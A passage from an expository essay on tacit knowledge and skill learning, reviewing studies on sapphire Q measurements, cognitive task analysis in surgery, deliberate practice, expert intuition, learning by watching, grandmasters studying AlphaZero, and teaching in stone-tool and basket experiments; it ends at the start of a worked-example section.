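Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, explains why the dispute was hard to settle. The experimenters hang the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum, set it ringing and time the decay. Friction at the thread or the clamp shortens the ringing, so a low reading can come from either poor technique or a poor crystal. Some Western physicists suspected that the Russians had special crystals developed for military use, and the Russians did nothing to clear this up. Nature's *A little knowledge* (2014) describes the mistrust that resulted.

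In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow. They did not get a high Q on either visit. Checkhov left a crystal behind, but after three weeks and 20 different suspensions, the Glasgow group had measured a Q of no more than about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and replied that this crystal was not as good as he had said. They believed him and kept trying. He returned in 1999 with another crystal, and after another week of work they measured more than 100 million. They got a similar result with a crystal grown in the United States, so the high Q did not depend on Russian sapphire. One of them later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

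The Russians had published more of their method than one might expect. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues recommended a fatty film, such as pork fat, where the thread touches the crystal. It also included a diagram with a very short thread, but a reader could easily take it as schematic. No description specified how much fat to use. Checkhov used fine Chinese silk instead of Glasgow's steel piano wire, and he sometimes greased it by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had skin too dry for this, so their notebooks recorded whose grease was on which thread. After one disappointing run, an experimenter told Collins he could tell from the look of the grease band on the crystal that there had not been quite enough.

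The Glasgow group had been pumping air out of the chamber for two and a half hours before each measurement. Checkhov halved that time and saved the best vacuum for the final run. When the Glasgow physicists got the same Q several times in a morning, they were inclined to accept it, whereas he would go on making tiny adjustments for days. A film of one successful measurement would show his short thread and the greasing, but not the days of failed attempts, so a learner might wrongly conclude that the first respectable result was the right one.

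The visits brought silk thread, crystals and confidence as well as knowledge, so Collins cannot say how much of the success was due to tacit knowledge alone. He thinks trust mattered a good deal. The Glasgow group became convinced of the Russian results after a few days in Moscow, without seeing a high Q, and this conviction kept them going through months of failure. Collins compares this to learning to ride a bicycle. Someone who expected to learn in one minute would fall off a few times and decide that cycling was impossible. He suggests that scientists publish a few sentences on how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes. A visit may not have been essential, because in July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian results independently, using a tungsten wire.

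### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins eventually concluded that he had been using the term "tacit knowledge" for several things. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), he divided it into three kinds according to what prevents people from writing it down. The definitions below follow the publisher's description on Chicago Reference and Collins's summary, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. The traffic example comes from an article by Collins that Kiesling (2010) quotes in *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*.

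| Kind | Why it goes unsaid | Example | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The expert is keeping a secret or does not realize what the learner needs to know | Keeping the laser's wire short | Yes, a piece at a time |
| Somatic | The body can do it, but the person cannot describe how | Balancing on a bicycle | Yes, in principle, though reading it would not enable a person to ride |
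| Collective | It belongs to a community, and people pick it up by taking part | Riding a bicycle in traffic | Not as far as anyone can foresee |

Most skilled work involves all three. A full account of how a master baker handles dough could still omit how much a loaf may vary before it is unacceptable, which depends on the standards of the people who eat bread. Collins now says that much of the laser builders' tacit knowledge was relational. The laser study is therefore good evidence that written reports omit things builders need, but weak evidence that nobody could have written them down.

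Polanyi's steering rule is the standard example of somatic knowledge written down, and Collins takes it to mean that cycling is less tacit than it seemed. Thornton objects that the rule describes the task but leaves the cyclist's own knowledge as tacit as before. In *Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015), Léna Soler and Sjoerd Zwart offer the sensible remedy of always specifying for whom something is tacit, and when. For example, knowledge of the short wire was tacit for a visitor in 1971 but is explicit for anyone who has read Collins.

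Collective tacit knowledge is the most disputed kind. Stephen Turner argues in *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn such things by dealing with one another, not that a group knows anything beyond what its members know. On Turner's view, a cyclist's sense of traffic comes from many separate encounters with drivers, so a large enough set of recorded encounters might convey much of it. Collins's view implies that the set would always be incomplete, because the customs of the road keep changing.

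### Recovering knowledge by interview

If much of what experts leave out is relational, a good interviewer should be able to recover it. *Cognitive task analysis*, which the military developed, combines structured interviews with observation to identify these unstated cues and decisions. The interviewer asks about the order of the steps, the points where the expert makes a decision, the reasons for each choice, and common mistakes and how to correct them.

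Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, used the method on colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel. They chose three surgeons at the University of Southern California who had a reputation as outstanding teachers, and proceeded as follows:

1. They filmed each surgeon teaching a colonoscopy to an inexperienced trainee, after asking the surgeon to think aloud and describe every step and decision.
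2. Each surgeon then described the procedure again from memory and added anything he or she might have left out.
3. An interviewer went over the film, asking the surgeon about the decisions and the difficult parts.
4. From the three surgeons' answers, the researchers drew up one list of 26 essential steps and another of 16 decisions.
5. They compared what each surgeon had said while teaching with the two lists.

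The whole analysis took about 30 hours. The surgeons had covered the following items in their teaching:

| Surgeon | Steps mentioned (of 26) | Steps with an explanation of how to do them (of 26) | Decisions mentioned (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16 | 13 | 7 |
| B | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| C | 13 | 7 | 6 |

These counts are calculated from the published percentages, which fit the 16 decisions given in the paper's abstract and appendix but not the 14 given in its body. On average, the surgeons left out nearly half of the steps and about two-thirds of the decisions, and did not explain how to do about two-thirds of the steps.

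Sullivan, Yates and colleagues (2014), in *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations*, studied cricothyrotomy, an emergency procedure in which the surgeon cuts into the front of the neck to open an airway. They filmed three experts teaching it and then interviewed them. They also interviewed three other surgeons so that the 46-item reference list would not depend on the teachers alone.

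| Type of item | Number on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 14 | 10 (71 percent) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51 percent) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73 percent) |

The experts explained how to carry out an action only 13 percent of the time. While teaching, they mentioned about 40 percent of all 46 items. In the interviews, they recalled 44 percent without help and 66 percent when the interviewer prompted them. Focusing on the description without having to teach a student therefore made little difference, while good questions added about 11 items. Even with prompting, each expert left out about a third of the list, so a project that relies on a single expert will miss a good deal.

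### Interpreting the omissions

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues explain the omissions by saying that practice makes a skill automatic, so experts lose conscious access to the steps. This may explain many of the omissions, but it cannot explain all of them. The colonoscopy list begins with obtaining the patient's informed consent and checking that the equipment works. A surgeon who doesn't mention consent is surely still aware of it, and may think it too obvious to say. Other items, such as choosing between a hot and a cold wire loop to remove a growth, come up only with certain patients. The researchers acknowledge that a more difficult case might have led the surgeons to say more.

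The researchers also scored only the surgeons' words, whereas a trainee in the room could see what the surgeons did. The film would have shown many of the actions that the airway experts did not mention, but not most of the decisions. For example, a film can show a surgeon pushing the camera forward, but not that she considered stopping. The missing decisions are therefore a more serious problem than the missing actions for anyone learning from recordings.

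A study that checks for omissions against a list compiled from experts will undercount them if every expert forgets the same step even under questioning, and overcount them if the list includes things that a good surgeon can safely skip. The colonoscopy list came from the same three surgeons who did the teaching, and only one analyst worked on it, so nobody knows whether another analyst would have produced the same list. Each study used three experts from one university, so the percentages are rough, but errors in the lists would have to be very large to account for omissions on this scale.

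A list can also include a decision without conveying the knowledge needed to make it. One of the 16 colonoscopy decisions is how hard one can push without harming the patient. A trainee who reads this learns that there is a limit but not where it is, and a surgeon presumably judges it partly by feel. Ryle saw the same problem in teaching chess by maxims, and questioning the surgeon further may not solve it. Practice on patients or models, with someone to say when a push is too hard, seems a more promising way to learn the limit.

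### Training based on the recovered knowledge

If the omitted steps matter, trainees should do better when their teachers include them. Colleen Tofel-Grehl and David Feldon combined earlier studies of such training in a 2013 meta-analysis. Edwards, Coombs and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, cite it as evidence that the approach helps people become competent quickly. They also did their own meta-analysis, limited to surgery, for which they found 12 studies with 327 participants. Ten of the studies were randomized trials.

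Trainees who learned from the recovered knowledge scored 1.36 standard deviations higher than conventionally trained ones on tests of their knowledge of the procedure (95 percent confidence interval 0.67 to 2.05). Their technical performance was 2.06 standard deviations better (1.17 to 2.96). If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught this way would outscore about 91 percent of the comparison group in knowledge and 98 percent in performance. Each estimate comes from only four trials.

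Gains this large deserve some suspicion, and some of the comparisons were unfair. In a trial on repairing a broken thighbone, one group used an interactive website based on cognitive task analysis and the other used a technical manual, so the website format itself may have helped. *Cognitive Training in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review of similar trials, includes one on knee surgery with 16 residents in which the comparison group received no additional learning materials. Edwards and colleagues point to another trial in which a study day and a multimedia program, both based on cognitive task analysis, worked equally well, which suggests that the medium may not matter much. A better test would give both groups the same kind of program but include the recovered decisions in only one group's version.

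The benefit also seems to depend on who is learning. In two trials with only medical students, the training did not improve technical performance. Edwards and colleagues suggest that students need some surgical experience before they can use such advice, which agrees with the Dreyfus brothers' view that guidelines mean little to a novice. But the reports of both trials also do not describe how the developers obtained the experts' knowledge, so the material may have been poor. In another trial, 100 medical students studied a wrist operation, and those who used an app based on cognitive task analysis averaged 89.3 percent on a multiple-choice test, against 75.6 percent for those who watched a video lecture. Students can therefore learn the content, but the test did not measure whether they could operate any better.

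Only one of the 12 studies reported results for patients. In that study, trainees learned to insert a catheter into a large vein. There were two complications in the conventionally trained group and none in the other, but the trial was probably too small for this difference to mean much.

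## Studies of practice, feedback and watching

Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues attributed the surgeons' omissions to practice, which makes a skill automatic. The psychologists Paul Fitts and Michael Posner gave a classic account of this change in *Human Performance* (1967). In the *cognitive* phase, learners work out what the task requires, often by talking themselves through it, and make large mistakes. In the *associative* phase, they connect particular cues with particular actions, and their mistakes become smaller and rarer. In the *autonomous* phase, the skill needs so little attention that a driver can change gear while holding a conversation. Fitts and Posner thought each phase merged gradually into the next, so unlike the Dreyfus model, their account doesn't depend on sharp boundaries.

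K. Anders Ericsson, who spent most of his career studying expert performance, thought this was true of everyday skills but not of expertise. Ericsson and Harwell (2019) argue in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* that people make everyday skills automatic within weeks or months to save effort. Experts keep refining their mental picture of what they are trying to do, which gives them more control, and they can describe their plans when asked to think aloud. This fits the airway surgeons, who recalled 50% more items once an interviewer questioned them.

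### What changes with practice

Improvement is usually fast at first and then slows down. For tasks scored by time, a formula called the *power law of practice* often describes it well:

$$T_N = T_1 N^{-\alpha}$$

Here $T_N$ is the time taken on attempt number $N$, $T_1$ is the time taken on the first, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that is larger for people who learn faster. Suppose a trainee takes 100 seconds to tie her first surgical knot, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. Her tenth knot will take about 50 seconds, her hundredth about 25 and her thousandth about 13. Each tenfold increase in practice halves the time, so her time per knot falls by about 50 seconds over the first ten knots and by only about 12 over the last nine hundred.

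Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom reported in 1981 that a power curve fitted improvement on tasks as different as reading inverted text and playing a card game. But many such curves are averages over several people. In 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and Douglas Mewhort reanalyzed the data of individual learners and found that an exponential curve usually fitted better. On an exponential curve, the remaining room for improvement shrinks by the same proportion with every attempt. Averaging the results of learners who improve at different rates can produce a power curve even if none of them follows one.

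The formula includes the number of attempts but not what the learner finds out from them. Ericsson and Harwell describe video recordings of children aged seven to nine practicing music alone. The children did not recognize their mistakes, so they played the piece through a few times and hardly improved. Skilled people can also practice a lot without getting better. In a study by Krampe and Ericsson, older expert pianists had practiced alone for an average of 57,739 hours and young experts for 17,927, but the older pianists did not play better. Much of their practice only maintained what they could already do, and aging may have offset some further gains.

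Practice also changes what people see. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess positions for five seconds to a master, a good amateur and a beginner, who then tried to set up the pieces from memory. With positions from real games, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur about eight and the beginner about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master did no better than the others. His advantage therefore came from knowing patterns that occur in chess, not from a better general memory. The numbers are rough because there was only one player at each level. Later experiments also found that masters keep a small advantage even on random boards. The patterns must come from experience, but the experiment does not show whether the master learned them by playing or by studying other people's games.

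### How much practice explains

In 1993, Ericsson, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer proposed that experts differ mainly in how much *deliberate practice* they have done. In their main example, a violin teacher gives a student a goal suited to her weaknesses and an exercise for reaching it. The student knows what she wants to hear, can tell at once how far each attempt falls short, and tries again. The researchers asked 30 violin students at a music academy in West Berlin to estimate how many hours a week they had practiced alone in each year since taking up the violin. On average, the better players had practiced more, and the researchers rejected any important role for innate ability.

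*The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* (Macnamara and Maitra, 2019) repeated the study with 39 violinists in Cleveland. Its interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know that there were groups. The 1993 paper mentions no such precautions, so its interviewers may have unconsciously encouraged the answers they expected.

| Group | Average hours alone by age 18, Berlin | Average hours alone by age 18, Cleveland |
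|---|---|---|
| Best | 7,410 | 8,224 |
| Good | 5,301 | 9,844 |
| Less accomplished | 3,420 | 4,558 |

In Cleveland, the good violinists had practiced more than the best ones, though this difference could easily be due to chance. Both groups had practiced far more than the less accomplished group. One of the best violinists estimated only 3,978 hours of practice by age 18, which is below the less accomplished group's average and hard to reconcile with Ericsson's original theory. However, the best and good groups may not have differed much in skill. Teachers had nominated both, and the best violinists did not have significantly more successful competition entries. If the two groups were about equally good, Ericsson's theory would predict similar hours.

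Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*, combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants to measure how strongly hours of practice correlate with performance. The square of this correlation is the share of the variance in performance that practice explains. In games, for example, the correlation was 0.51, so practice explained 26 percent of the variance.

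| Field | Participants | Variance explained by practice |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 1,291 | 26 percent |
| Music | 1,259 | 21 percent |
| Sports | 2,633 | 18 percent |
| Education | 5,631 | 4 percent |
| Professions | 321 | Less than 1 percent |

The overall figure was 12 percent. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald published a *Corrigendum* in 2018, and Ericsson and Harwell give the overall figure as 14 percent. The figure for professions is much less certain than the others because it comes from only seven results.

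Practice can be effective even when the percentage is low. If every violinist in a study had practiced for 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could have played without it. The percentages measure how much of the difference in skill between people is associated with practice, not how much practice improves any one person. They also do not establish causes. The psychologist Robert Sternberg points out that people tend to give up what they do badly, so talented people may practice more because they are talented.

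The estimates also depend on how researchers measured practice. Practice explained 20 percent of the variance when they interviewed people about their past, 12 percent when they used questionnaires, and 5 percent when someone had kept a log at the time. Logs should be more accurate, which suggests that successful people may overestimate their past practice. But no log has covered an expert's whole development, so the 5 percent figure may be low partly because years of practice are missing.

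Ericsson mainly argued that most of these studies did not measure deliberate practice. In *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, Ericsson (2020) objects that the meta-analysis included attending lectures. In one sports study, the practice total included hours spent watching the sport on television. His critics reply in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* that the 1993 paper described deliberate practice as activities specially designed to improve performance, but measured it as time spent practicing alone.

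Ericsson and Harwell reanalyzed the studies, keeping only those that measured solitary or individually supervised practice and an objective or otherwise reproducible level of skill. Only 14 of the 157 results remained, and in these practice explained 29 percent of the variance. They then corrected for errors of measurement. On a scale where 1 means no error, they assumed a reliability of 0.6 for people's estimates of their practice and 0.8 for the measures of performance. Dividing the squared correlation by the product of these numbers gives

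$$\frac{0.54^2}{0.6 \times 0.8} \approx 0.61,$$

or 61 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If the practice estimates had a reliability of 0.8, the same calculation would give 46 percent. Macnamara and colleagues (2016), in *The relationship between deliberate practice and performance in sports*, also considered a wide range of reliabilities and still found that practice explained well under half of the variance, but they used the broader set of studies.

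The reanalysis gives little support to the idea that a teacher must design the practice. The correlation with performance was 0.56 for practice under a teacher's guidance and 0.51 for practice without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the Cleveland study, hours of teacher-designed practice also explained no more than hours of practice alone. *The meta-analyses of deliberate practice underestimate the effect size* argues that the crucial element is fitting the practice to the individual, which many of the studies did not measure. That could be right, but showing it would take an experiment that varies the fit and holds the hours constant. Ericsson argues convincingly that the meta-analysis mixed very different activities, but so far the evidence for his claim that the right kind of practice explains nearly everything is weak.

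### When experience leads to good judgment

Macnamara and colleagues also sorted the activities by predictability. Practice explained 24 percent of the variance in highly predictable activities such as running, 12 percent in moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4 percent in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, two psychologists with opposite views of experts, had already proposed an explanation for such a pattern. Kahneman was known for demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually considered a single plan, imagined how it would go and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), they set out to map their disagreements and found that they mostly agreed.

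They adopt Simon's view that intuition is recognition. A cue in the situation brings an answer to mind from memory. Intuition is therefore trustworthy only when the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them. The table applies these two conditions to several of their examples.

| Judgment | Are there reliable cues? | Can people learn them? |
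|---|---|---|
| A nurse in intensive care senses that a newborn has an infection | Yes | Yes, by seeing many sick infants |
| A fire commander senses that a house is about to collapse | Yes | Yes, by attending many fires |
| A firefighter judges a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding | Perhaps | No, because such fires are too rare |
| A trader predicts the price of a stock | Unlikely, because the price already reflects public information | No |
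| A political expert forecasts events many years ahead | No, because history is too complex | No |

At first, the nurses could not say how they recognized the infections. Interviewers using cognitive task analysis went through particular cases with them and identified a range of cues they had used, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so relying on general knowledge would have misled a nurse.

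Kahneman and Klein also use a 1992 review by James Shanteau, who looked for professions in which experience produces real skill. He found it in livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, accountants and insurance analysts, among others. He found poor performance in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. Admissions officers show why feedback matters, since they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may judge unpaid bills well but signs of fraud badly, so it makes more sense to check the conditions for skill task by task than for a whole profession.

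Some feedback makes judgment worse. Early in the twentieth century, a physician often had intuitions about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. He had plenty of cases and clear results, but he wrongly concluded from them that his intuitions were accurate.

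An expert's confidence also doesn't show whether the conditions have been met. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were practically worthless, but he felt he understood each candidate as strongly as before. A record of his interviews would not include those statistics.

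### Watching without practice

*Easier Seen Than Done* (Kardas and O'Brien, 2018) surveyed 500 people, and 72 percent called watching the most effective form of help with a new skill, ahead of written and spoken instructions. Kardas and O'Brien then tested how much people gained from watching the same short video 20 times instead of once.

In the darts experiment, the video showed a person hitting the bull's-eye. Some participants predicted how many points they would score with one dart, and others threw one. In a second experiment, people watched a moonwalk, predicted the rating strangers would give them for their own attempt, and then performed it on camera. In a third, participants traced a maze on a computer track pad that reversed the direction of their movements.

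| Task | Predicted score, 1 viewing | Predicted score, 20 viewings | Actual score, 1 viewing | Actual score, 20 viewings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darts (0 to 100 points) | 34.2 | 43.6 | 26.8 | 21.2 |
| Moonwalk (rating from 1 to 10) | 3.2 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Tracing (0 to 100 percent) | 56.4 | 67.8 | 48.1 | 49.2 |

The extra viewings raised predictions on all three tasks but did not significantly change performance on any. The experiments could have missed a small benefit. In the tracing task, which had 270 participants, the data are compatible with a true gain of up to about seven points, but people expected a gain of more than eleven.

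Two further experiments investigated where the false confidence came from. In one, viewers of a tablecloth trick felt they had learned more from repeated viewings only if they could see the performer's hands. When the video showed just the table and the cloth, they felt they had learned little more from 20 viewings than from one. In the other experiment, people watched a juggler 20 times and rated how much they had learned. Those who then held the bowling pins for a minute, without juggling them, lowered their rating from 3.1 to 2.2 on a seven-point scale. Writing an explanation of the technique or reading the pins' weight and dimensions made almost no difference to the ratings. Kardas and O'Brien conclude that viewers learn what the steps look like but overlook how it feels to perform them. This fits Polanyi's view of skill, although the juggling experiment measured only people's opinions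 of their ability.

These results support only limited conclusions about watching in general. Everyone saw the video at least once, so the experiments do not measure what people learned from the first viewing. People who watched 20 times saw the same dart throw each time, whereas 20 different throws might have shown them what successful throws have in common. Each person also made only one attempt, immediately after watching, and Kardas and O'Brien acknowledge that people who watch more might learn faster once they start practicing.

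In a 2006 meta-analysis, Derek Ashford, Simon Bennett and Keith Davids compared practice alone with practice plus watching a demonstration. They looked separately at the form of a movement, such as how the arm and wrist work together in a throw, and its result, such as how close the ball lands to the target. Watching improved form by about 0.77 standard deviations but results by only about 0.17. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who also watched would show better form than about 78 percent of those who only practiced, but better results than only about 57 percent.

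This difference makes sense for a skill like darts. A beginner can copy the stance and arm swing from a video, but if she lets go a few hundredths of a second late, the dart still misses. The gain in form may also partly reflect how form is scored. If the score measures resemblance to the person in the demonstration, people who never saw that person are at a disadvantage, even if their technique works just as well. Form is the whole result in the moonwalk, and extra viewings did not improve it, but everyone in that experiment had seen the dance and nobody had practiced it.

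### Grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Kardas and O'Brien suggest that watching may have failed partly because the tasks were new to the viewers. There is evidence that people mentally simulate an action they are watching mainly when they have performed it themselves. Chess grandmasters studying another player's moves are much better placed to learn by watching than people who have never tried the moonwalk. In one experiment, grandmasters studied the moves of AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without using any human games, and became stronger than any person.

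Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for ideas, or *concepts*, that human players did not seem to use. They represented each concept as a direction in the numbers inside the program's neural network, and looked for positions in which the same concept favored the program's chosen plan over its alternatives. They kept only concepts that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. From the remainder, they removed concepts that human games could account for equally well.

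Four grandmasters, including current and former world champions, took part. Each first tried to find the best move in a set of positions, four for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's move and the continuation it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions based on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described the concepts to them.

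| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the four players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two, for an average gain of 0.85 positions per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, but the published counts imply at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than reported.

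The study also had no comparison group that tried both sets of positions without studying AlphaZero's moves. The second set may by chance have been easier, although the researchers assigned positions to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it less likely with grandmasters, who look for unusual ideas anyway. But the scores may understate what the players learned, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments and then chose another, which counted as wrong.

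The continuations showed the grandmasters the moves AlphaZero predicted would come next, and sometimes what would follow a different move, so they supplied some of the reasons that an ordinary game record lacks. In one position, a grandmaster developed his bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it further forward, so that Black would advance a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. After seeing this, the grandmaster worked out for himself that the pawn's advance gave White a target to attack. A beginner would probably have noticed only that the bishop took two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one.

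Even grandmasters could not always work out the idea. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes a concept that involved gaining space on the board while a pawn behind. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in such a position before any teaching. He then studied the program's continuations and approved of the plan, but chose a different move when a new position called for the same idea. The authors suggest that learning this concept may take more than four examples, but they did not test whether more examples or a sentence of explanation would have helped.

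## Experiments on teaching and explanation

To find out what explanation adds to watching, researchers have to compare learners who only watch a skill with learners who also have it explained to them. Archaeologists and psychologists have done this with stone toolmaking, because few modern adults know how to do it and because the researchers want to know how early humans passed on the skill.

### Making stone flakes

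A toolmaker strikes a lump of flint, called the core, with a hammerstone to knock off thin, sharp flakes. Success depends on hitting near the edge of the core, at a place where the struck surface meets the side of the stone at a suitable angle. Morgan, Uomini and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language*, studied how 184 students at the University of St Andrews learned to do this. Every student had a core and a hammerstone to practice with during a five-minute learning period, and then made as many good flakes as possible from a single core. Each of the five conditions except the first added something to the one before:

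1. The learner saw only the flakes a tutor had made.
2. The learner also watched the tutor making flakes, but they could not interact.
3. The tutor could also slow down, turn to give a clearer view and adjust the learner's grip.
4. The two could also gesture to each other.
5. They could also talk.

| Condition | Chance of a usable flake per blow (95 percent interval) | Usable flakes made | Share of flakes that were usable |
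|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 3 percent (2 to 5) | 16 | 55 percent |
| Watching | 4 percent (3 to 6) | 18 | 58 percent |
| Slowed demonstration and help with grip | 6 percent (4 to 8) | 20 | 72 percent |
| Gestures | 7 percent (5 to 10) | 22 | 72 percent |
| Speech | 10 percent (7 to 16) | 25 | 73 percent |

Morgan and colleagues report that speech quadrupled the chance that a blow would produce a usable flake, though their rounded figures give a little over three times. Learners who watched flakes being made did only slightly better than those who saw just the finished flakes, and the difference could be due to chance. The share of usable flakes rose most when the tutor began to demonstrate for the learner's benefit, without speaking or gesturing. Someone recording an expert could get part of this benefit by filming slow demonstrations from a good angle, but the learner would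 have no tutor to adjust their grip.

The researchers suggest that the strike is too fast for a watcher to see exactly where it lands. With a term such as "platform angle", a tutor can point out that the angle matters and discuss it with the learner. Transcripts show that tutors passed on such ideas when they were allowed to speak.

Learners had only five minutes to learn a craft that takes years to master. Morgan and colleagues concede that the groups might have converged with more time, but suspect that the gaps would first have grown. The figures in the table come from learners taught by one of two trained experimenters. Both experimenters had co-written the paper and knew which condition they were teaching in, so they may have taught more keenly in some conditions than in others.

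Most of the students learned from another student, in chains of up to five or ten people, and skill declined along each chain. By the fifth person, learners who could talk did about as well as those who had seen only finished flakes. Tutors further down the chain said less, and less of what they said was correct. Advice about the platform angle soon disappeared or became wrong, while advice about striking near the edge lasted longer. Talking therefore helped only while the tutor had correct advice to give, and five minutes of practice was too short for most students to rediscover what had been lost.

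### Copying a method

In Lombao, Guardiola and Mosquera (2017), *Teaching to make stone tools*, 30 beginners tried to copy a particular method, whereas the students in St Andrews could make flakes in any way they liked. In this method, the toolmaker turns the core over after each flake and strikes the scar left by the last one. Ten people only watched an expert while they worked on their own cores, ten could also exchange gestures with him, and ten could also talk to him. Half an hour later, they all worked alone. Everyone used identical bricks, which break in the same way as flint, so nobody had an easier core.

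| | Watching | Gestures | Speech | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blows that removed a flake cleanly | 10 percent | 19 percent | 22 percent | 60 percent |
| Flakes made by the method, with the expert present | 6 percent | 59 percent | 80 percent | 93 percent |
| Flakes made by the method, working alone | 2 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent | |

The three groups made almost the same number of flakes, between 341 and 357 each, so counting flakes alone would not have shown that how people learned made a difference. The people who watched struck more than twice as many blows to make theirs as the people who could talk, and they hardly used the method.

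The watchers failed even though the expert repeatedly turned his core over in front of them and they knew they were supposed to reproduce what he did. They seem to have copied the hitting without noticing that the order of the blows mattered. Gestures corrected this while the expert was there to point, but that group lost the method almost completely within half an hour. Lombao and colleagues think that what people learned through speech lasted better because a named idea is easier to remember and apply. With ten people in each group and a single teacher, the exact percentages are uncertain, but a difference between 53 and 5 percent is hard to attribute to luck.

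Two earlier experiments had found less benefit from speech. Morgan and colleagues describe one in which learners making a more complex type of stone tool did as well with gestures as with speech. But the experimenter judged each result only as a success or a failure, which could have hidden smaller differences.

### Managing without a teacher

People may not need a teacher even when having one helps them learn faster. Snyder, Reeves and Tennie (2022) tested this in *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission*. They left 28 people alone, one at a time, for up to four hours. Each had a round cobble, a block of granite, a lump of glass and a box held shut by a rope, with a reward inside. Nobody mentioned stone tools. All 25 people who had never seen anyone make a stone tool tried at least one recognized way of breaking stone, and 22 of them made and used a cutting tool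 without help.

Participants took an average of 36 minutes to produce their first sharp edge. The St Andrews experiment allowed five minutes of learning, so it is better evidence of how quickly people learn than of what they can eventually learn. The box also gave clear feedback, since an edge either cuts the rope or doesn't. But making one sharp piece of glass is much easier than following the method that the expert taught with bricks, and the box experiment does not show that people would discover that method alone.

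Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, gave people five minutes to build a basket from string, newspaper, tape, straws and other household materials, then measured how much rice it could carry over five meters. Ten people worked alone and built six baskets each. The other 180 worked in chains of six and built one basket each. The researchers varied what each person could learn from earlier builders in the chain, and counted how many of the second to sixth baskets broke.

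| Condition | What the builder had to go on | Baskets that broke, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | Own earlier baskets and their results | 15 |
| Examining | Other people's baskets and how much each had carried | 14 |
| Watching | The sight of other people building, without their results | 10 |
| Teaching | Conversation with earlier builders, without seeing anyone build | 1 |

Baskets improved in all four conditions, so teaching was not necessary for progress. The differences between conditions in how much weight the baskets carried could have been due to chance. Teaching did help to prevent breakages, and teaching chains produced six of the ten best final baskets. Carriers chose how much rice to load, but the taught builders' baskets did not carry less overall, so lighter loads do not seem to explain why fewer of them broke.

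The conversations in this experiment were with people who had just tested a basket and could say which part had given way. Watchers could not see this because the tests took place behind a screen, so their records had missing results. When builders did know how the previous basket had performed, they changed more of its materials if it had done badly.

Two differences help reconcile the results of the two kinds of experiment. The stone-tool chains began with a trained tutor, so skill could decline a lot, whereas the basket chains began with a beginner and had plenty of room to improve. Most people can also see why a basket holds rice, but few can work out the angle of the blow from a stone flake. Teaching matters most when people can't learn how something works from the finished product or from watching someone make it. In *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching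 promotes cumulative cultural evolution*, Christine Caldwell and colleagues found the same pattern with knots. People could learn simple knots by studying the finished knot or watching someone tie it, but they needed direct teaching for complex ones.

### Studying worked examples

A *worked example* is a problem written out with every step of its solution. It is a demonstration that the learner can study at her own speed, which removes the difficulty of following a fast blow. This one solves an equation for $a$:

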